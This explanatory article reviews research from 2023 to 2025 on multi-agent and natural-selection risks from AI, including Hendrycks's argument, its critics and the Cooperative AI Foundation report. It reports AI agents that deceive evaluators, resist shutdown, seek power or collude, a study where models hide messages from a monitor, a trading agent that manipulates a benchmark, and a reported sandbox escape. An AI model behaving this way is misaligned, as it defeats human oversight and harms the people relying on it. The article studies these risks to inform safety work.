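# How research groups brought multi-agent and selection risks into mainstream AI safety, 2023–2025

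## AI safety before 2023 and the arguments about many systems

AI safety is the field of research on keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It developed around a simple case in which one person or company is in charge of one AI system, and the worry is that the system will do something its makers did not intend. Most technical work before 2023 dealt with that case. A smaller body of work covered what happens when many AI systems interact and which kinds of system competition favors. Between 2023 and 2025, a few research groups brought these questions to much wider attention.

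### One assistant, then ten thousand

Single-system safety is research on making one AI model or agent reliable, controllable and faithful to its users' or developers' intentions. An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with some independence. For example, the developer of a personal assistant that books restaurants wants it to find its user a good table, keep to a budget, tell no lies and stop when told to.

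*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes three abilities that people need when they delegate a task to an AI system. Comprehension means understanding how the system works and what it will do. Instruction means conveying to it what it should do. Control means keeping or regaining hold of the situation when the first two have failed, for instance by shutting the system down. Much can go wrong with each. For example, if a developer scores a restaurant-booking assistant on confirmed bookings, it may learn to book tables that nobody wants. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system does well on a measure but defeats the measure's purpose.

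Even if a developer understands an AI assistant, has instructed it well and can switch it off, the assistant could still reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. This would please the user, who could choose a restaurant later and cancel the other reservations.

If ten thousand people used an assistant that overbooks, restaurants would be fully booked but half empty in the evening. Restaurants might then use their own assistants to haggle over deposits, users might drop any assistant that fails to get a table, and rival developers might copy whichever one overbooks most. Every assistant would have done what its user wanted, so making each one more obedient would not help and might well make things worse.

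### Three arguments and one petrol market

A multi-agent risk is one that arises, or becomes much worse, because several AI systems interact with each other and with people. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a simple model of a risk that meets this criterion. Several agents increase a measure that tracks their goals only up to a threshold *a*, and increasing it past *a* does damage. No agent can raise the measure by as much as *a* alone, but their combined effect exceeds *a*. For example, if the threshold is 10 and four agents each add 3, an engineer who tests them one at a time finds nothing wrong, but together they raise the measure to 12, which is past the threshold.

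Structural risks come from the incentives and institutions around AI, rather than from one faulty system or malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because analysts were sorting all AI risks into accidents and misuse. Their best example is Uber's fatal self-driving car crash of 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

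The Uber case involved a single AI system, so a structural risk need not be a multi-agent one. A structural risk can also be an accident. In the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author recommend treating structure as a way of looking at any risk. In their view, asking what share of AI risk is structural makes little sense, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular danger.

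The selection argument is that competition among AI systems and their users will favour traits that harm humans, even if nobody wants them. It is a structural argument in which incentives push people into bad decisions today and also change what kinds of AI system exist in the future. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) also classify it as structural. They place evolutionary pressures under the "AI race", the only one of their four sources of risk that they call environmental or structural.

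In 2017, German petrol stations began adopting software that adjusts prices using past prices, the weather and information about competitors. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 working paper in which Assad and co-authors found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 9% in markets with more than one station, and by 28% in markets with exactly two.

In the multi-agent reading, the programs learned to respond to each other in a way that kept prices high, which served each owner while drivers paid more. Testing one program against a rival with fixed prices could easily have missed this, so the remedy is to test programs together. In a structural reading, the problem is the competitive pressure on owners. An owner who goes back to setting prices by hand reacts more slowly than the station across the road. Replacing one owner or one program would not remove that pressure, which makes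 this a matter for competition law. In the selection argument, the problem develops over several rounds of contract renewals. Owners keep the software that earns the most and vendors imitate it, so programs that happen to avoid price wars spread, even though no one ordered a program that colludes. The remedy would have to change which programs get renewed.

The evidence does not support these readings equally. Hammond and colleagues reasonably take the figures as a strong sign of learned collusion, though Assad and co-authors measured margins, not how the programs arrived at their prices. The incentive to adopt is plausible on its face. On selection, a rise in margins after adoption cannot show whether the more collusive programs later displaced the others.

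### Lewontin's conditions

The core of the selection argument comes from biology. In natural selection, variants that survive and multiply more often become more common in a population. In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals differ, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations.

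*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) explains that the third principle is stricter than it needs to be. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, height will increase in the next generation even if being tall no longer brings any advantage by then. Lewontin's later wording requires only that offspring resemble their parents, so the conditions become variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, where fitness means the rate at which a type multiplies.

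Selection does not require genes. Lewontin remarked that cultural inheritance would do as well as any other kind. He also denied that selection needs a struggle over scarce resources. For example, two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster. Competition can also occur without selection. Hammond and colleagues note that rivals may compete fiercely in a setting where none of them can adapt.

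For AI models, variation would mean that the models in use behave differently, for example in how readily they deceive or how much risk they take. Companies create some of this variation when they adapt models to their own purposes. But many products run on a few underlying models, which limits the variation that selection can act on.

Inheritance would mean that new models resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse code, training data and designs, build new versions on old ones and imitate successful rivals. Godfrey-Smith argues that parent and offspring need only be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations.

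Differences in fitness would mean that developers and users keep, copy or imitate some models more than others. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which disease kills one type faster than another while nobody reproduces, and largely agrees with those who deny that such culling alone is evolution by natural selection. A company that retires an unpopular model has culled it, but selection in the full sense also requires later models to resemble the survivors.

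How fast individuals reproduce also matters. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, type A after one day and type B after two. Both types leave the same number of offspring per individual, but if they start in equal numbers, A outnumbers B by 32 to 1 after ten days. Several standard statements of the conditions, including Lewontin's later one, miss this case because they include the number of offspring but not the time taken to produce them. Similarly, a line of AI models whose developer releases successors twice as fast could become dominant without any single version being more popular.

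Godfrey-Smith argues that the line between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance in biology, and that many ordinary cases of natural selection depend on preference and choice. It therefore seems that AI systems can meet the conditions for natural selection even though people choose among them, as phones and breakfast cereals arguably do too. But meeting the conditions doesn't show that harmful traits will spread. Breeders have also produced helpful animals such as guide dogs, and the conditions imply only that some traits will spread, other things being equal, without determining which.

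The selection argument therefore needs two more premises: that the traits that help an AI system spread tend to harm people, and that people cannot or will not select against those traits. The dispute is about these premises, which Hendrycks (2023) tried to support in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.

### Why the arguments had low standing

Around 2020, few safety researchers worked on multi-agent or selection risks. Critch and Krueger observed that much of the technical research then cited as relevant to catastrophic risk concerned one person delegating to one system. They found this focus understandable, because if AI destroyed humanity, one might say that the system "did not do what humans would have wanted", and getting a system to do what even one person wants was still hard. Many researchers also expected the worst danger to come from one dominant AI. Manheim accepted that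 the arguments for ranking that danger higher were valid, but defended work on multi-agent failures because they were already happening.

This stemmed from a disagreement about which problems to work on first. Optimists thought technical researchers should solve the case of a single system and leave the rest to diplomacy and law. Critch and Krueger acknowledged that the Montreal Protocol supported this view, since governments signed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. As a counterexample, they cited the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which competing firms' trading algorithms interacted faster than anyone had planned for. They also argued that one powerful system would lead to many, because its creators would want to sell copies and other laboratories would want to reproduce it. They did not predict which view would prove right and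 asked only for early preparation.

Hammond and colleagues later attributed the neglect partly to the rarity of advanced multi-agent systems, most of which ran in tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Computer scientists had worked on interacting agents for decades, but until recently they had mostly studied pure cooperation or pure competition, rather than cases where interests partly overlap, such as restaurant bookings and petrol pricing.

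Critch and Krueger thought that the science-fiction image of AI catastrophe put some academics off the whole subject. This was a further handicap for arguments about machine evolution, which are closer to that image than most. Biologists had their own reasons for caution. Lewontin complained in 1970 that theories of selection above and below the level of the individual organism were abundant, while direct evidence for them was almost completely absent. Anyone who applied the theory to software that did not yet exist was open to the same complaint.

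Three works from these years still anticipated later work on multi-agent risks. Manheim (2019) classified five ways interacting systems can fail and noted that safety researchers were not yet focusing on them. Critch and Krueger sorted 29 research directions by whether one or many people delegate to one or many AI systems. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a new field, arguing that much AI research had focused on the intelligence of individual agents and that the ability of groups to cooperate now deserved attention too.

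### Four tests of standing, and four groups

Whether an argument is mainstream is a separate question from whether it is correct, so it needs separate evidence. An argument's standing can be judged by whether peer-reviewed journals and conferences publish work on it, whether large funders pay for that work, whether government reports on AI treat the risk as one to prepare for, and whether the leading AI companies research the risk and test their models for it.

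The first test is the easiest to pass. Manheim passed it in 2019, yet six years later Hammond and colleagues could still call multi-agent risks understudied. The company test is harder. It requires a company to change what it studies and tests, and having employees who write about these risks is not enough. Seven of the eight people who wrote the 2020 cooperative AI proposal had posts at DeepMind, and staff of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta helped write the 2025 report, but Hammond and colleagues state that contributing to the report does not imply an employer's endorsement.

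Four groups did the most to bring these arguments to a wider audience after 2023. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published Hendrycks's selection argument in March 2023. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI systems, published the report by Hammond and colleagues in February 2025 as its first technical report. In January 2025, members of the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague and their co-authors argued that AI could lead to gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation step by step. The fourth group is a loose set of academics who, from about 2019, applied evolutionary theory and the mathematics of complex systems to populations of people and machines.

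These groups overlap. Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak of the Prague group co-wrote the Cooperative AI Foundation's report with several of the academics, so agreement among the four groups is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

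## The Center for AI Safety's natural selection argument

Lewontin's conditions leave open whether the traits that spread among AI systems will be harmful. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in March 2023 that many of them will be. His argument has four steps:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition among companies and among militaries makes selection strong, so that it outweighs much of what careful developers intend.
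3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. The most influential AI agents will therefore tend to act against human interests, even if some developers build agents that don't.

In the slides for his machine learning safety course, Hendrycks presents the first step as an advantage over other arguments about AI risk. Most of those arguments require training to go wrong and give an AI a goal nobody intended, which a sceptic can doubt will happen. Hendrycks thinks selection will certainly operate and that the only question is how intense it will be. This is less of an advantage than it sounds, because selection for helpfulness would be just as certain.

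### How competition would pick the agents

Hendrycks expects there to be many different AI agents, partly because groups of varied models tend to make better predictions than any single model. He lists four traits that could make an agent fitter, meaning more likely to spread. Being useful is plainly good for the user, but merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining resources or influence may not be.

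He illustrates the second step with companies that give their agents slightly different rules. One company's agent must never break the law, while another's must not get caught breaking it. The second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so it should do at least as well and sometimes better. Its owner gains customers, and competitors copy the agent. Human oversight may erode in the same way. If a company checks its AI's marketing campaigns for a year and finds nothing to correct, it will be tempted to save money by dropping the checks. Each company has a reason to take the next step towards a lawbreaking agent that nobody supervises, even though no one wants that outcome.

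Hendrycks also thinks selection would be fast, because AI agents that modify and copy themselves could go through many generations in minutes, while human generations take decades.

In an appendix, Hendrycks addresses the objection that people will do the selecting and can choose well-behaved agents. He argues that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so it makes little difference whether one calls the process artificial or natural selection. In their *Overview*, Hendrycks and colleagues say that humans have only "nominal influence" over AI selection, and they cite OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 but adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise capital. Several of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which later decided that it had to sell products too.

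Hendrycks's other evidence comes from the history of AI, in which the field gave up some transparency for performance at each stage. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could read. The later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger, but its reasoning was much harder to follow. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers discovered only after release.

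This is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety property that developers value. It is weaker evidence for the third step, because an opaque system is not necessarily selfish. Developers adopted deep learning because it worked, not because opaque programs had resisted them. The history of OpenAI and Anthropic similarly shows pressure on companies, which may or may not affect the character of their models.

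### "Selfish" without a self

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends to. Information here means whatever later agents copy, such as code or learned habits. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite with no malice or plan. It makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host.

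By this standard, an AI behaves selfishly if it takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless, if it is a companion so charming that its owner refuses to switch it off, or if it helps engineers build more capable successors that the engineers understand less well.

The definition usefully avoids speculation about what machines want, but it is so broad that the power loom would arguably qualify. That breadth makes the third step easier to accept and the conclusion less frightening. Hendrycks points out that selfishness in his sense doesn't entail seeking power or preserving oneself. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder counts as selfish, because it protects relatives that carry the same genes. Yet the catastrophe he fears involves agents that deceive people, gather power and resist being switched off. He needs separate reasons to expect those traits, and the main one he gives is that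 they would help an agent spread.

Natural selection has also produced a great deal of cooperation, so Hendrycks asks whether any of the mechanisms behind it would protect humans. In direct reciprocity, one individual helps another and expects a favour in return. In indirect reciprocity, helping earns a good reputation, which attracts help from third parties. Both depend on the other side having something to offer. He remarks that people seldom cooperate with ravens, and that an AI far more capable than any human would likewise gain little from cooperating with us. AI agents could still gain from cooperating with each other, which would leave humans out.

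Kin selection favours helping relatives, who probably carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton found that a gene for altruism spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of the two individuals, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the altruist, both counted in offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for giving up one offspring to help a sibling spreads only if the sibling gains more than two. Hendrycks's paper reverses the inequality, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. Between an AI and a human, *r* is close to zero, so hardly any benefit to the human would be large enough. Between two copies of the same AI, *r* is close to one, so kin selection would make AIs favour each other.

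Hendrycks also considers group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. He argues that a group of humans and AIs would have an advantage only as long as the humans added something, and that animals that cooperate within a group, such as chimpanzees, can be vicious to outsiders. He also does not want to rely on intelligent machines becoming moral by reflection. That would work only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, they happen to be good for humans, and AIs act on them.

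This part of the argument holds for AI agents left to themselves, but it has little bearing on agents that people choose. Guide dogs, for example, are not closely related to their owners, and their ancestors became gentle mostly because breeders kept the gentle ones. The argument therefore depends on its second step, the claim that competition leaves people with little real choice.

### Remedies, and a place under "AI race"

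Hendrycks discusses three kinds of countermeasure and finds faults in each. The first is better training objectives, the scores by which developers reward a system. He suggests, for instance, a "moral parliament" in which simulated delegates for rival ethical theories bargain over what an AI should do. But an agent can satisfy an objective during testing and misbehave later, just as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly in emissions tests but polluted on the road.

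The second is internal safety, which includes tools for inspecting a network's workings and an "artificial conscience" that vetoes immoral actions. He worries about self-deception here, because an agent that sincerely believes its dangerous plan is harmless would pass an honesty test.

The third kind of measure is institutional. Hendrycks wants AI to be regulated as aviation is. He also wants a coalition of AI agents, which he calls an "AI Leviathan", to band together against any agent trying to seize power, though he accepts that the coalition might collude against humans. Since every measure has weaknesses, he recommends using several at once.

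The paper's conclusion is more political. In it, Hendrycks calls for supporting safety research, withholding rights from AIs over the next several decades, and cooperation among companies and countries to "extinguish competitive pressures". He opposes early rights because they would limit people's ability to weed out dangerous systems. The call for cooperation follows most directly from his argument. If competition determines which AIs survive, a safe design helps only when the companies using it stay in business, so safety rules have to bind their rivals too.

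This also explains where the argument appears in the *Overview*, published that June. Its chapter on the AI race begins with armies that hand decisions to machines to keep up with their enemies, then turns to companies that cut corners on safety. It introduces evolution only after these examples, to "re-frame" the same trend. Deception and power-seeking by individual systems get a separate chapter on rogue AIs, although the evolutionary section predicts both. The remedies for the race include safety regulation, human oversight of important decisions, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. None of them depends on the evolutionary argument, so a reader could reject it and still accept the chapter's advice.

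The *Overview* also has a better example of harmful selection than most of those in the original paper. Social media companies keep and refine the formats and algorithms that hold users' attention longest and drop the rest, while rivals copy the most successful ones. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the result as "survival of the most addictive". Although people make every choice in this process, it can still spread a trait that is bad for them.

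### From a tenth of the market to half

The argument's urgency depends on how quickly agents are replaced. Suppose that restricted agents, which never break the law, hold 90% of a market and unrestricted agents hold 10%, and that the ratio of unrestricted to restricted agents rises by a factor of 1.2 with each cycle of replacement and expansion. Unrestricted agents would then hold just under half the market after 12 cycles, 54% after 13 and 91% after 25. Regulators would have over a decade to react before unrestricted agents passed half the market if each cycle lasted a year, but only about three months if it lasted a week.

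The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematics of such change, gives the same result. When agents pass on their traits unaltered, it reduces to:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ average *w*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is fitness (the factor by which a type multiplies in one cycle) and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when agents with more of the trait multiply faster. Let *z* be 1 for unrestricted agents and 0 for restricted ones. The covariance is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 and average fitness is 1.02, so the unrestricted share rises from 10% to about 11.8% in the first cycle.

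If buyers instead prefer obedient agents, perhaps because they fear fines or don't want an assistant that lies, and restricted agents grow 1.2 times as fast as unrestricted ones, the covariance becomes negative. After 13 cycles, the unrestricted agents have shrunk from 10% of the market to 1%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases. The outcome depends on whether misconduct helps or hurts an agent's sales, which depends on buyers, laws and rivals and can't be derived from the theory of natural selection.

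The economist Tyler Cowen made much the same complaint in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and asked why Hendrycks offered none while putting the probability of doom above 80%. One of the two ingredients Cowen suggested for a model is that people will, at least early on, keep and recommend the AIs that please them, and most people do not want a ruthless assistant.

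The other is the principal-agent contract, which gives an agent a stake in the results of its work for a principal. In standard theory, if the agent doesn't mind risk, the principal can let it bear the full gains and losses of its work, and it will then work as hard as the principal wants. If the agent dislikes risk, it will do somewhat too little. If the agent does nothing useful, people stop investing in it, which again selects against bad agents.

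Cowen's first ingredient is the stronger one. Hendrycks's own list of fit traits starts with usefulness, but the paper never weighs it against the harmful traits further down. The second ingredient is harder to apply, because a contract motivates only an agent that wants the payment, and works only if the principal can tell good results from bad. Cowen also objected to some of the evidence, including Hendrycks's story about people in colonial Delhi who bred cobras to collect a bounty on them, which he thought was probably false.

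Hendrycks doesn't seem to have answered Cowen directly. That June he restated his case in the *Overview* and in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Dan Hendrycks on Why Evolution Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The *Overview* comes closest to a reply, arguing that people often choose what is convenient now over what is good for them later, and that if selfish AIs have a competitive edge, some competitor will choose them. This is a reasonable guess about the sign of the covariance, but the argument doesn't include a model.

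In 2026, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* made what it calls a first attempt to adapt the mathematics of biological evolution to AIs that design their own successors. Like Cowen, it assumes that humans will at first decide which systems get computing power, and therefore which lineages grow. It focuses on what happens as a system's success also comes to depend on how well it designs and spreads its descendants.

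### Dogs, wolves and Darwinian spaces

The fullest criticism came from the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). They agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that selection will occur, and then predicts selfishness, which is typical only of blind selection, where nobody is choosing with a purpose.

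Boudry and Friederich make the distinction precise using the idea of Darwinian spaces, from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. A Darwinian space is like a graph on which each evolving population has a position. Its axes measure properties such as how faithfully individuals copy themselves, whether small changes in a trait make small changes in fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own qualities rather than luck. Paradigm cases, where selection can build complex adaptations, lie in one corner. Further out are marginal cases, such as empires, which compete and grow but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves without mutating. They argue that AI is far from the paradigm corner in several respects.

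Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection "loses traction" on AI because of horizontal transmission, in which individuals acquire traits from contemporaries as well as from parents. AI companies constantly borrow each other's ideas, so their models don't descend in separate lines. This weakens the analogy with animals, but it is not obviously reassuring. Antibiotic resistance spreads faster because bacteria pass the genes for it to their neighbours. Similarly, AI companies can copy a rival's profitable misconduct, so it can spread before the rival's products displace theirs.

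Another difference is that engineers direct the process. They can redesign a system from scratch, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small modifications. They also have some idea in advance of what a change will do, and they decide which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider this choice of versions the most important kind of direction, because even random variation can produce good results if an intelligent selector chooses among them.

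Their analogy for this is domestication. Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, yet most breeds are meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. By the same test, AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. OpenAI's staff decided what to build and release. GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

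Boudry and Friederich think that describing cocker spaniels' genes as using floppy ears to manipulate breeders explains nothing when we already know who selected the trait and why. The same objection could apply to several of Hendrycks's examples of selfish AI, such as the charming companion.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated does not mean safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army may select AI systems for killing. This matters more than they allow, because domestication protects the breeder's interests, and an AI may harm other people. A petrol station owner who renews the contract for a price-setting program is, in their sense, breeding it for a trait that costs drivers money.

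They do consider whether fierce market competition might produce dangerous AI even if nobody wants it, and respond with the examples of aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Critics of nuclear power once predicted that competition would erode its safety, but it became one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated.

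Hendrycks did not quite claim that competition always erodes safety, which is the claim these examples refute. He also cites aviation, as proof that regulation works, and Boudry and Friederich list strict regulation and liability law among the pressures that made flying safer. Air passengers are also unusually well placed to select for safety, because a crash kills the passengers themselves and is widely reported, whereas users of an addictive app learn of the harm slowly, if at all.

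Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two ways in which AI may be harder to manage. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list every possible failure in advance, as they roughly can for a nuclear reactor, and its inner workings are opaque. They reply that many uses will bring many kinds of testing, and that breeders managed for millennia without knowing what a gene was. They argue that neither difference gives a reason to expect selection for dominance in particular. That seems right, though it doesn't rule out many other harms.

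The two sides agree on one point, that AI systems that started copying themselves without human supervision would "go feral", like domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich accept that many generations of unsupervised competition for computing power and money could produce AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They quote a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army breeds the perfect soldier by walling off millions of robots to fight for control of the factory that makes them.

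But they doubt that even autonomous AIs would evolve blindly for long, because intelligent systems would prefer to plan their own development. This makes natural selection less worrying but offers little reassurance about AI overall, since a system that directs its own evolution need not do so for our benefit. They admit that such scenarios could be dangerous for other reasons.

In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary for a general audience, Boudry (2025) reports that the exchange left Friederich less worried about evolution making AI selfish, though still worried about other routes to disaster, and led Boudry to take evolutionary scenarios more seriously.

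### Selecting by appearances

Breeding works only if the breeder can see the trait, and Hendrycks argues that selection against selfish behaviour fails when agents can tell they are being watched. He compares them to people with violent inclinations who behave well whenever they might be punished. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, because an agent that hides selfish motives already has them, and selection was supposed to explain where they came from. A properly Darwinian explanation would need each generation to be a little more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and correcting it.

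The charge is fair against the idea of a scheming agent, but it doesn't apply to a simpler possibility. Imperfect inspection can select for misconduct that is hard to see, even if agents have no motives and plan nothing. In the earlier example, unrestricted agents grow 1.2 times as fast as the others. If buyers catch and discard a quarter of them in each cycle, their growth factor falls to 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9, and their share drops from 10% to under 3% after 13 cycles. But some unrestricted agents will be harder to catch. If buyers catch only a tenth of a certain type, its growth factor is 1.08, and starting from 10% of the market it would pass half after 29 cycles. The break-even detection rate is one in six.

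A version of this dispute appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. In April the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI*, which distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. Boudry answered with a letter in July, and the three replied. According to Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, their main points were that deceptive behaviour already emerges from training and that, as systems grow more complex, people will be able to judge them only by their outward behaviour.

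Boudry grants the second point and again compares AI developers to dog breeders, who also selected for outward traits. He answers the first by saying that language models show only the appearance of deception, because their future propagation doesn't depend on whether they deceive anyone. This is hard to accept, because if developers keep the version that scores best with human judges, and a version can score well by misleading those judges, then misleading them affects which version developers build on. The distinction between deception and its appearance also matters little to someone who relied on the answer.

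The NESS (2026), a science blog, pointed out another weakness in the dog comparison when commenting on *Evolvable AI*. Humans have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves. A breeder can usually tell whether a dog is gentle, but may be a poor judge of a system that understands the test better than the breeder does.

Some critics of Hendrycks also expect human choice to produce a harmful trait, though not the one he stresses most. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that nothing in AI development selects for domination. It argues that AI will probably become sycophantic because developers and users select it for pleasing people, and that the danger is chatbots reinforcing unrealistic beliefs until people's views become more extreme. Hendrycks had made a similar prediction under the heading of appearing useful. There is fair agreement that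 selecting AI for pleasing people can cause harm, but the evidence that it leads to agents that seize power is much weaker.

### Escaping the breeder

Whether AI evolution will go on resembling breeding depends on who controls the copying. *Evolvable AI* calls for centralised and complete human control over AI reproduction, according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute. The paper warns that AI could evolve quickly, since an AI can pass on what it has learned and improve its own design, while an animal's descendants must wait for useful mutations. Boudry thinks the danger is further off. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an essay for the magazine Quillette, he treats the paper's two scenarios as much the same as his own distinction between domestication and blind evolution. He also supports the paper's proposal to ban the release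 of self-replicating agents, so the disagreement is now mostly about urgency.

The distinction between breeding and evolution in the wild may be too simple. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) divides AI evolution into three kinds. In the Darwinian kind, selection acts on existing variants. In the Lamarckian kind, later systems inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. In the agent-directed kind, the AI decides where to search for improvements, as it might when running experiments for its developer. The developer would still approve each release, as a breeder would, but would select from variants the AI chose to try. This would count as domestication under Boudry and Friederich's test of who controls reproduction, though people would make fewer of the decisions that shape the result.

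Agents could also escape. A commenter on Boudry's essay thought that the boundary between domestic and feral AI had already collapsed, and cited a 2026 incident in which an agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that containment can fail, but evolution in the wild would also require copies that persist outside human control, differ from each other and make further copies.

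*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), an openly speculative paper, considers a less conspicuous route to selection risk, in which an agent keeps running after its owner dies. It compares such agents to feral animals, which adapt to new pressures rather than reverting to their wild ancestors, and so may lose the good behaviour that breeders selected for. It also draws on animal law, which holds owners responsible for harm done by their livestock but holds nobody responsible for a feral pig. Nobody would be responsible for an ownerless agent either, and most of Hendrycks's remedies assume that there is a developer or company to regulate.

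## The Cooperative AI Foundation's report on multi-agent risks

Hendrycks's argument depends on a single mechanism, selection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, followed early discussions with UK officials. It describes three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail and seven factors that can lead to failure. Selection is only one of the seven, so a reader who sides with Boudry and Friederich against Hendrycks can still accept most of the report.

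### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The three failure modes differ in what the agents are trying to achieve and in whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to act together. In conflict, their goals overlap only partly, and they reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. This definition is much wider than the everyday one, so two fishing fleets that never meet are in conflict if they empty a lake that could have fed both for years. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example as sellers in a market.

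Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with their own experiment. They trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on questions and answers about driving. One copy learned American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Another model described a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind, and each copy then chose a move. The two copies blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without the extra training blocked it in 2 of 40.

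The result was almost guaranteed, since the researchers had trained the two drivers to pull to opposite sides. Hammond and colleagues don't report pairing two copies trained on the same country's rules, which would have helped show how many failures came from the clash of rules and how many from the training itself. A driver that pulls left on American roads would also fail when tested alone, so ordinary testing of single systems would probably catch this fault. The experiment illustrates incompatible conventions but gives little evidence of how often real agents will have them. Hammond and colleagues call it a simple experiment that may not reflect real driving. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer models.

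On conflict, the report cites a 2024 study in which Piatti and co-authors gave 15 language models a shared resource to manage, such as a lake to fish or a pasture to graze. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In games like this, once one agent takes too much, the others often start taking more too.

The main real-world case of collusion is the German petrol stations. Hammond and colleagues add a laboratory study by Motwani and co-authors, in which one model hid a message in ordinary-looking text for another to decode while an equally capable model monitored the text. GPT-4 got messages through undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the older GPT-2 could not do it.

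Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI improves, because agents with the same goal benefit from communicating and will get better at it. It may remain a problem when agents must make split-second decisions. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because they come from the agents' interests, which more capable agents are better at pursuing. The hidden messages fit this pattern, though three generations of one company's models are a small sample.

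### Six factors besides selection

The risk factors are mechanisms that can produce any of the three failures. Two of them are old subjects in economics. One is information asymmetry, where one agent knows something another doesn't. For example, a used-car buyer who can't trust the seller may turn down a good car. AI agents can also exploit such gaps. In one simulation, a trading program that had learned only to maximise profit misled other traders by manipulating a financial benchmark.

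Agents that cannot make trustworthy commitments may miss deals that would help both sides, but the ability to make such commitments also lets agents make credible threats. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for launching nuclear weapons if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It was a convincing deterrent because it left little chance to call off a launch, but that also made any mistake irreversible.

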